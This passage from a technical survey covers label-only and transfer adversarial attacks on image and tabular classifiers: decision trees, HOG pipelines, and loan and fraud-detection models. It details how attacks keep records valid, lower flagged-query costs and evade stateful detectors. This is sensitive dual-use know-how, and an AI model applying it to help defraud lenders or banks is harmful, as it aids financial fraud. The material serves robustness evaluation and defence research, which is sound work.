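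The network's lead is less certain than the figures suggest, because small changes made by attacking a decision tree are a weak test of a neural network. Images made by attacking the tree had an average L1 change of about 1%, compared with 11.5% for the other images.

An attacker without the training data can build a substitute from the target's labels. Papernot and colleagues start with 100 images, query the target for their labels and train a first substitute, f. They then add a shifted copy of every image,

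x + λ · sgn(J_f[c(x)]),

where c(x) is the target's label for x, J_f[c(x)] is the slope of the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the size of the shift. They query the target for the labels of the new images, retrain the substitute and repeat. The number of images doubles each round, so three rounds take 800 queries in total.

With some refinements, a neural-network substitute agreed with the neural network, logistic regression, SVM and nearest-neighbour targets on 84% to 89% of test images. It agreed with the decision tree on only 61%, and logistic-regression substitutes agreed with the tree on 34% to 42%. Although the tree was the hardest model to imitate, it was the easiest to fool with images made using other models. This suggests that a substitute can be used to fool a target without copying it closely if the changes to the images are large.

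Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96% of the altered images and Google's mislabeled 89%. Amazon's service used logistic regression, while Google had not disclosed its method. The 800 queries were enough for 10,000 altered images, whereas Brunner's attacks typically needed hundreds or thousands of queries for each image.

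This took a shift of 0.3 in the pixels, or 77 steps. Both classifiers also misclassified about 8% of unaltered images, and the experiment didn't include random changes of the same size for comparison. A label-only attack takes more queries but can keep reducing the change it makes to the image. It also needs no substitute model, which Brendel and colleagues called one of its main advantages.

### A 2026 test on gradient histograms

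The digits experiment left open whether hand-crafted features would filter out changes designed to fool a neural network. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this with HOG features on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They enlarged the images to 64 by 64 pixels, altered them to fool VGG16, a convolutional network, and gave them to four conventional classifiers that used HOG. Of the eight settings tested, seven changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps, and one allowed 8.

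At the limit of 4 steps, the classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy. Hsain and colleagues conclude that HOG provides no inherent defence against such attacks. However, their test has a serious flaw. They altered the same images that they had used, in clean form, to train the classifiers, so the "original" accuracies come from images the classifiers had already seen.

One HOG setting also has cross-validation results, which measure accuracy on clean images held out from training. The table compares the three figures. The altered images come from the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method.

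| Classifier | Clean images, not seen in training | Clean training images | Altered training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The kernel SVM appears to lose more than half its accuracy, falling from 74.3% to 31.0%, but it classified only 33.4% of new, unaltered images correctly. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for which each clean training image is its own closest match, did slightly better on altered training images than on clean new ones. For these two classifiers, the attack may have done little more than stop them from recognising images they had memorised. They also produced the two ends of the headline range, 16.6% for nearest neighbours and 59.1% for the kernel SVM.

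The linear SVM gives much better evidence. It was about as accurate on new images as on training images, so memorisation can't explain its fall to 27.4%. Across the seven settings with the smaller limit, it lost about 25% to 40% of its accuracy. AlexNet, another convolutional network, lost 14% on the same kind of altered images. HOG therefore did not protect the linear SVM, though one classifier on one dataset is limited evidence about image classification in general.

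The classifiers' low accuracy also limits the practical meaning of the result. Before any attack, three of the four got about two thirds or more of new images wrong, so few people would rely on them. Hsain and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds. In two settings with identical HOG features, a small neural network trained on those features was 48.5% and 42.0% accurate on clean images, so differences of a few points between settings may be noise.

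Larger HOG blocks seemed to make both SVMs more robust, but they did not help the decision tree. With blocks of 3 by 3 cells instead of single cells, the linear SVM kept 73% of its accuracy under attack, up from 65%, and the kernel SVM kept 69%, up from 42%. However, the larger blocks also produce five times as many features, which may make it easier to memorise images.

### Why one step transferred better than ten

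The single-step method did more damage than ten-step projected gradient descent in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting. On VGG16 itself, the ten-step method did more damage, reducing accuracy to about 1%, compared with about 18% for the single-step method. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the ten-step method exploits details specific to VGG16 that HOG discards, while a single step damages the edges that HOG measures.

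This may be partly right, but the effect is not limited to hand-crafted features. AlexNet, which learns its features, also did worse on the single-step images, with accuracy falling to about 77%, compared with 83% on the ten-step ones. The size of the changes could also contribute, because a single step moves nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, while repeated steps can leave many pixels short of the limit. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful control for both methods.

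The reported cosine similarity between original and altered images also looks wrong. At the limit of 8 steps, Hsain and colleagues give an average of 0.83, where 1 means the images point in the same direction. For a picture of ordinary brightness, changes that small should leave the similarity above 0.99. Either they calculated it on something other than plain pixel values, or the changes were larger than stated. AlexNet's modest loss makes the first explanation more likely.

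### What resizing and cropping cost an attacker

Even a neural network is usually part of a longer pipeline, because most systems resize or crop a photograph first. Label-only attacks still work on these systems, but they are much less efficient if they ignore the preprocessing. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured this effect on a ResNet-18 network. The HopSkipJump attack needed an average L2 change of 3.6 against the network alone. When the system first shrank the photograph from 1,024 pixels square to 224, the change rose to 16.5 or 25.5, depending on the resizing method.

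The figure of 16.5 is for a method that keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. If an attack spreads its change evenly over the photograph, only 1/21 of the change's squared length survives, so the whole change must be √21, or about 4.6, times as long. Multiplying 3.6 by √21 gives 16.5, the measured value. For cropping from 256 pixels square to 224, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.14 and a change of 4.1, and the measured value was 4.2.

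The attack also wastes queries, because two images that differ only in discarded pixels get the same label and the second query adds no information. Extra queries do not solve this. In a test of another label-only attack, the average change stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and the version that ignored the resizing never caught up with the one that allowed for it.

An attacker who knows the resizing method can run the attack on the small image and then enlarge the result. If M is the matrix that shrinks the original x to z, and z* is the altered small image, the closest full-size image that shrinks to z* is

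x* = x + M⁺(z* − z),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a standard way to reverse a calculation that has many possible solutions. This reduced the average change from 16.5 to 3.7 for the first resizing method, and from 25.5 to 6.0 for the second, which averages neighbouring pixels.

The attacker can also work out the preprocessing from labels alone. Sitawarin and colleagues first use about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one step in one pixel but get different labels. They then alter both images in a way that the suspected preprocessing would remove. If neither label changes, the guess is probably right, because almost any change that reaches the classifier would give both images the same label. On publicly hosted models, this took about 49 queries for common resizing settings, and an average of 632 when the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels.

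Preprocessing can make a system look robust when it is not. With strong JPEG compression in front of the network, the HopSkipJump attack had to change the image by 9.2 on average. A version adapted to the compression needed only 1.5, less than the 3.6 needed without compression. Brunner found that a milder JPEG filter reduced his stronger attack's success rate from 97% to 71%, and called this a moderate improvement in robustness. His attack was not adapted to the filter, so some of the drop may reflect wasted effort by the attack. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, found most defences for the resizing step ineffective once a label-only attack targeted the resizing and the model together.

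Sitawarin and colleagues tested only neural networks, but hand-crafted features discard even more of the image. The HOG pipelines that Hsain and colleagues tested first convert each photograph to grey, which leaves one value per pixel instead of three. An attack that spreads its change evenly over all colours would need a change about √3 (1.7) times as large as one that changes only the grey value. Changes far from SIFT's chosen points have little effect on its features, unless they create a new point there. Brunner's attack did not use such facts about the features, so an attacker who did might remove some of the small advantage his pipelines had over the network.

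## What changes when the inputs are table rows rather than pixels?

A label-only attack on table rows must follow rules that image attacks can mostly ignore. Pixels share one scale and the attacker can change any of them, whereas a loan application mixes euros, months and categories, and the applicant controls only some of its entries. An attack that ignores these differences can return a record that no lender would process, or one that goes back to its original class once someone corrects it. These problems come from the data, so they affect neural networks as well as trees. Attackers also tend to get fewer queries, because a lender may take days to answer and a bank may close an account after a few blocked payments.

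Take an invented application to a lender that charges 1% interest a month:

| Column | Value | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared income | €30,000 a year | The applicant |
| Loan amount | €10,000 | The applicant |
| Term | 24 months | The applicant, who can choose 12, 24 or 36 |
| Employment | Temporary contract | The applicant, who picks one of three categories |
| Monthly instalment | €470.73 | Nobody directly, because it follows from the amount, term and interest |
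| Missed payments | 1 | Nobody, because it comes from a credit bureau |

### Which changes count as small

Suppose the applicant could get the loan approved either by declaring €5,000 more income or by borrowing €1,000 less. In the training data, incomes run from 0 to €500,000 with a standard deviation of €25,000, and loan amounts run from 0 to €40,000 with a standard deviation of €10,000. If an evaluator scales every column to run from 0 to 1, the income change is 0.01 and the loan change is 0.025. If they divide by the standard deviation instead, the two changes are 0.2 and 0.1. Which change is smaller depends on the scaling. A few very high incomes cause the reversal, because they increase the range far more than the standard deviation.

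Rajhans and Khawarev set their limit at 0.3 standard deviations, which is a different amount in each column's own units. They also applied it to text fields they had turned into numbered codes, where a value between two codes means nothing.

Rescaling the columns doesn't change what a tree predicts, because training finds the same splits with rescaled thresholds. For trees, the choice of scale affects only how an evaluator measures changes to a row and how an attack searches for them. A neural network trained on rescaled columns is usually a different model, and its actual robustness may change too.

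Categories need a different treatment. Most systems use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Switching from a temporary to a permanent contract changes two columns by 1 each. The distance is 2 under L1, 1.41 under L2 and 1 under L-infinity. Every other switch has the same distances, however easy or hard it is in real life. An attack that may change each column by at most 0.3 cannot switch a category.

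### How a repair can undo an attack

HopSkipJump treats every column as a continuous number. Suppose an application records employment type in three columns (permanent, temporary and self-employed) as (0, 1, 0), and a tree rejects it if the "temporary" column is above 0.5. The attack might return (0.20, 0.49, 0.05), which the tree approves, but a valid application must have a 1 in one column and 0 in the others. The usual repair sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0. This restores (0, 1, 0), so the tree rejects the application again.

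Rounding can have the same effect. If the training data contain loans of 24 and 36 months but nothing in between, a tree will often put its threshold halfway, at 30. Suppose it approves terms above 30 and the attack stops at 30.01. Rounding to a whole month gives 30, which the tree rejects, but rounding to the nearest term on offer gives 36, which it approves. The outcome depends on whether the repair follows the lender's actual rules.

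Columns that depend on others cause a third kind of reversal. Suppose a tree approves instalments below €450, and the attack lowers the instalment to €449.99 without touching anything else. The lender's system recalculates it:

instalment = amount · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. The result is €470.73 again, so the tree still rejects the loan. Borrowing €9,550 would bring the instalment down to €449.55, but this changes two columns, and the model may respond to both.

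*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repairs undo attacks on a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. The researchers attacked 1,000 records, once without repair and once with rounding and one-hot repair after the search.

| Attack | Goal | Success without repair | Success after repair |
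|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Any other class | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| HopSkipJump | "Benign" | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Any other class | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| Boundary Attack | "Benign" | 100% | 12.2% |

Without repair, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The success rates in the third column are therefore weak evidence of how well real attacks would work.

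The lower rates after repair don't show that the model is robust either. A2PM, an attack designed to respect the rules of a table, changed the predicted class of 89.2% of the same records. It benefits from information about how the data are distributed, which a label-only attacker may lack. But HopSkipJump was also at a disadvantage, because the repair came after its search had ended, when it could no longer respond if a record went back to its old class. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules at every step of the search. Their own rules cover whole numbers and categories, but not links between columns such as the instalment formula.

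### Keeping the search among valid records

An attack can convert each candidate into a valid record before sending it as a query, a step known as projection. In the example, the attack would turn (0.20, 0.49, 0.05) back into a temporary contract, get a rejection from the tree, and keep searching. The attack can also keep the original value in every column that the applicant can't change.

The halving argument still holds in a weaker form. As in Lowd and Meek's method, the attacker changes one field at a time to turn the rejected application into an approved one. With 20 fields, halving takes about five queries to find a step where the label changes. This works only if every record along the way is valid and the locked fields of the two applications match. HopSkipJump also can't take the tiny steps it uses to estimate the direction of the boundary, because no contract type is a tiny step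 away from another.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, tested these remedies on an XGBoost model trained on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications. One-hot encoding turned its 20 features into 61 columns. They treated rejected applications as frauds and attacked the 82 in the test set that the model classified correctly. Each row of the table adds one modification to the row above it. The last two columns count changes to the ten features they assumed a human reviewer would check.

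| Version of the attack | Success rate | Invalid values, Boundary Attack | Invalid values, HopSkipJump | Reviewed fields changed, Boundary Attack | Reviewed fields changed, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Model's own threshold | 100% | 47.6% | 87.0% | – | – |
| Repair during the search | 100% | 0% | 0% | 592 | 554 |
| Cost per field | 100% | 0% | 0% | 214 | 465 |
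| Locked fields | 100% | 0% | 0% | 228 | 418 |

The standard software failed because it used a decision threshold of 0.5, while the model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192. The software therefore stopped at applications that the model still rejected. An evaluator working with a copy of the model could easily make this mistake, but someone attacking a live system wouldn't, because they would see the real decision.

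Repairing records during the search removed all the invalid values without lowering the success rate. Locking four features, including age and credit history, didn't lower it either. But even in its final version, HopSkipJump changed about five reviewed fields per application, which a careful reviewer might well notice. The Boundary Attack changed fewer than three.

The cost per field replaces the ordinary distance, which treats all columns alike. Cartella and colleagues multiply the change in each field by

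αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv],

where h is 1 if reviewers check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are weights. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. A field that reviewers check and that has an importance of 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.95. An equally important field that they ignore gets 0.05, so the attack prefers to change that one. Lowd and Meek had already used costs per feature against spam filters in 2005, but here the costs reflect the risk that a person notices the change.

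The cost of a change can also be measured in money. *Boundary on the Table* describes a formulation by Kireev and colleagues in which the attacker minimises the cost of the change minus the gain from the new decision. A change that costs €600 is therefore not worth making for a €500 fraud, however small the change looks in the table.

### What a fraud benchmark found

Some benchmarks for tabular attacks effectively exclude trees. *TabAttackBench* (2025) covers 11 datasets, but its five attacks come from work on images and all normally need gradients, which trees lack. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does include XGBoost, alongside a neural network and a mixed ensemble, and tests them on three payment datasets and one loan dataset.

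An evaluator can run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid records afterwards, or build the rules into the attack. The table compares the two methods by how many valid records changed class on the neural network, averaged over three training runs. The attack followed gradients and could change each column by at most 0.1 after scaling.

| Dataset | Discard invalid records afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair and lock columns |
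|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, discarding invalid records makes the network look almost impossible to fool, because the ordinary attack nearly always breaks the instalment formula. Recalculating the instalment at each step produces thousands of valid successes. Locking the columns that borrowers can't control raises the number further, even though it restricts the attack, probably because the attack then invalidates fewer records by altering columns that other rules link. The share of valid records rose from 78% to 100%.

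Locking columns stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded on the online payments. Zeng and colleagues explain that, for these payments, the network relied on information a customer can't alter. A model, whether a network or a tree, is harder to attack when its most useful columns are outside the attacker's control.

The benchmark still provides little evidence about attacks that change categories. Each column can change by at most 0.1, so the original category's column stays at 0.9 or above, the others stay at 0.1 or below, and the one-hot repair always restores the original category. An attacker who could choose another loan purpose might find successful attacks that these tests could not.

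XGBoost is the only model for which the benchmark has no results with the rules built into the attack, because that attack needs gradients. The benchmark has partial results for HopSkipJump on XGBoost, measured by PR-AUC, a score for how well a model ranks frauds above genuine payments. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of frauds or defaults in the data. HopSkipJump reduced XGBoost to about that level on two datasets. Its score fell to 0.185 on the loans, where 20% default, and to 0.002 on a fourth dataset, of anonymised card payments, where 0.17% are frauds.

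Square Attack, limited to changes of 0.1, left the score on the card payments at 0.774. HopSkipJump has no such built-in limit, so the difference may be due more to larger changes than to a better attack. The loan result also comes from a single training run.

Discarding invalid records can reverse how models rank. On the online payments data, Square Attack left XGBoost with the lowest score of the three models, 0.037, and the neural network with the highest, 0.109. After Zeng and colleagues discarded the invalid records, XGBoost had the highest score, 0.548, and the neural network the lowest, 0.432. Neither ranking shows which model would best resist an attacker who produces only valid records from the start.

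### From the record to the payment behind it

A valid record may still describe a payment that nobody can make. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the rows a classifier receives, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as payments or programs. A system can turn each object into a row, but there is often no way to turn a row back into an object. An attacker may therefore know which row would succeed and still be unable to create an object that produces it.

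Suppose a bank blocks a payment of €900, and a search over rows shows that the model would accept the same payment at €300. Three payments of €300 would move the same sum, but the second and third would also raise the number of payments that day, which is another input to the model. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. If x is the original row, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the search established only the label of x + δ, but the model receives x + δ + η.

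They list four things to specify for a real attack. The first is which changes the attacker can make. The altered object must also keep its purpose, which here means moving €900. It should look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, it must survive any processing before the classifier, such as a system that merges payments to the same recipient.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the row succeeds. The reverse holds if the attacker can also produce an object for every permitted row, as with an image whose pixels they can set one by one. A certificate that no permitted row changes the class therefore covers the real objects too, but a row that does change the class may not match any object the attacker can produce. How hard it is to make a change in reality varies between columns. A loan applicant can easily declare a different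 income, though the lender may ask for a payslip, while changing the age of an account takes time.

This gap also exists for classifiers other than trees. Pierazzi and colleagues used real apps to evade a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps, so the gap is an obstacle but not a reliable defence.

An attacker can avoid turning altered features back into a real object by altering the object itself and querying the classifier with it, just as an attack on pixels avoids reversing a hand-crafted pipeline. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) ran a label-only search on real PDF files against two detectors and used a separate test to confirm that each altered file still worked.

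### Slow, noisy and costly answers

A lender may answer too slowly for the usual attacks. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found that HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach a moderate L2 change on ImageNet photographs. At one loan decision a day, that would take almost five years. Attacking a record with 20 columns might require far fewer queries, but even 100 would take more than three months.

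Human review makes the answers less consistent, because two reviewers may decide differently about the same application. An attacker could submit the application several times and take the majority answer, but repeated applications look suspicious. If the model counts recent applications, each query also changes that count in the next query's input, so the attacker can't query the same record twice.

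A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. Cartella and colleagues used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a fraud-detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and accepted six, about one in seven, without human review. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could be quite different. Cartella and colleagues disclosed nothing else about the system.

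The cost of a query can also depend on the answer. A payment that the bank accepts costs the attacker little, but a blocked one may lead to a closed account. Debenedetti and colleagues call the second kind a flagged query and write the total cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of all queries and of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. In their test, the classifier returned the class that the attack was trying to escape for 953 of HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries. If a query costs €0.01 and a flagged one €5 more, the attack costs about €4,783, and nearly all of that comes from the flagged queries. For the Boundary Attack, the flagged share was 84%.

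Ordinary halving is wasteful at these prices because about half of its queries land on the flagged side. The attacker can instead start at the accepted end of the line and move towards the original in small steps until the first flagged answer. This is the egg-dropping puzzle with a single egg, where the goal is to find the highest floor from which the egg can fall without breaking. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flagged answer, then go back one large step and continue with small ones. The table compares the methods on a line with 1,000 positions at the same prices.

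| Search | Queries | Flagged queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | About 5 | About €25 |
| Small steps | Up to 1,000 | 1 | Up to €15 |
| Large steps, then small | Up to 64 | 2 | Up to €10.64 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into existing attacks. Their version of RayS, a label-only attack that minimises the L-infinity change, needed less than half as many flagged queries as the original, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. HopSkipJump was much harder to adapt because it uses most of its queries for random probes around the boundary, and the attacker can't know in advance which ones the system will flag. The adapted version reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed hundreds of times more ordinary ones. It is worth using only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one.

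Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, aim to reduce total query cost rather than only the number of flagged queries. They replace binary search with a more cautious search that relies less on queries likely to be flagged, and they shift random probes towards the side of the decision boundary where queries are not flagged. Like Debenedetti and colleagues, they worked on image classifiers.

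Rounding also matters on real systems. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial image filter that accepts only whole pixel values, so the smallest step was 1/255, about four times as coarse as the attack's usual precision. The filter was much harder to evade than their other targets, and they suspect rounding was the reason. Steps in a table are often far coarser, such as one more missed payment or a different type of contract.

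### Detecting the search

Many detectors, including Blacklight, recognise an attack by its nearly identical queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of this approach. Innocent queries, such as frames from a security camera, can also be nearly identical. And because detectors compare queries with a quick approximation, an attacker can craft similar queries that the approximation scores as different. Lee, Fang and Chang evaded Blacklight this way.

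Their own detector first picks out groups of similar queries, using secret randomness in the comparison to make the detector harder to trick. It then examines the scores the model gave the queries in each group. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern over time that ordinary traffic should lack. The operator already has these scores, so the method also works when customers see only a label.

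In tests with HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and two score-based attacks, the detector found up to 100% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. An earlier detector found 97%, with a false-alarm rate of 42%. A 6% rate is still too high for automatic bans. If one in 1,000 query sequences is an attack, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Lee and colleagues tested image classifiers, and their results may not carry over to payments. A tenant who pays the same rent to the same landlord every month produces almost identical records. The check on scores might clear some of these customers, but only a test on payment data could show how many. However, a fraudster can't open bank accounts as freely as accounts on an image service, so it is harder to spread queries across accounts.

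### What comes from the trees

The attack success rates in *Boundary on the Table* differ too little between models to suggest that validity rules protect trees in particular. The paper tested an attack on credit-card approvals that turns every candidate into a valid record and changes a category only by replacing it with another. The attack succeeded in 95.7% to 96.1% of cases against a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost, 96.8% against the neural network TabPFN, and 97.4% against logistic regression.

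The paper's description of the attack as label-only is doubtful, because the attack uses SHAP values to decide which columns to change. These values estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's output, and calculating them normally requires the model's scores, or at least many more queries than the search itself. The comparison between models is still useful because the attack used SHAP values against all of them.

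Rounding affects attacks on trees differently from attacks on neural networks. If the training data contain people with one existing loan and people with two, a tree that splits between them usually puts the threshold at 1.5, so a value such as 1.6 stays on the same side when rounded. A neural network's boundary might be at 1.2. An attack that starts at 1 and stops at 1.21 would then succeed, but rounding would return the value to 1 and the original class. With a tree, this reversal mainly happens where the training data have gaps, as with the terms of 24 and 36 months.

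Near a flat boundary, about half of HopSkipJump's random probes land on the flagged side, but nearly all do at a corner where many features must cross their thresholds together. A tree's corners are therefore harder than a smooth boundary for an attacker trying to limit flagged queries.

Trees have an advantage for an evaluator with full access, because the exact search can include the table's rules. In the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, one equation can require the three contract columns to add up to 1, and others can fix the locked columns at their original values. Once the interest rate and the term are fixed, the instalment is proportional to the amount, so the evaluator can solve the program once for each of the three terms and keep the smallest change. If the solver finishes, the result is the smallest valid change that gets the loan approved.
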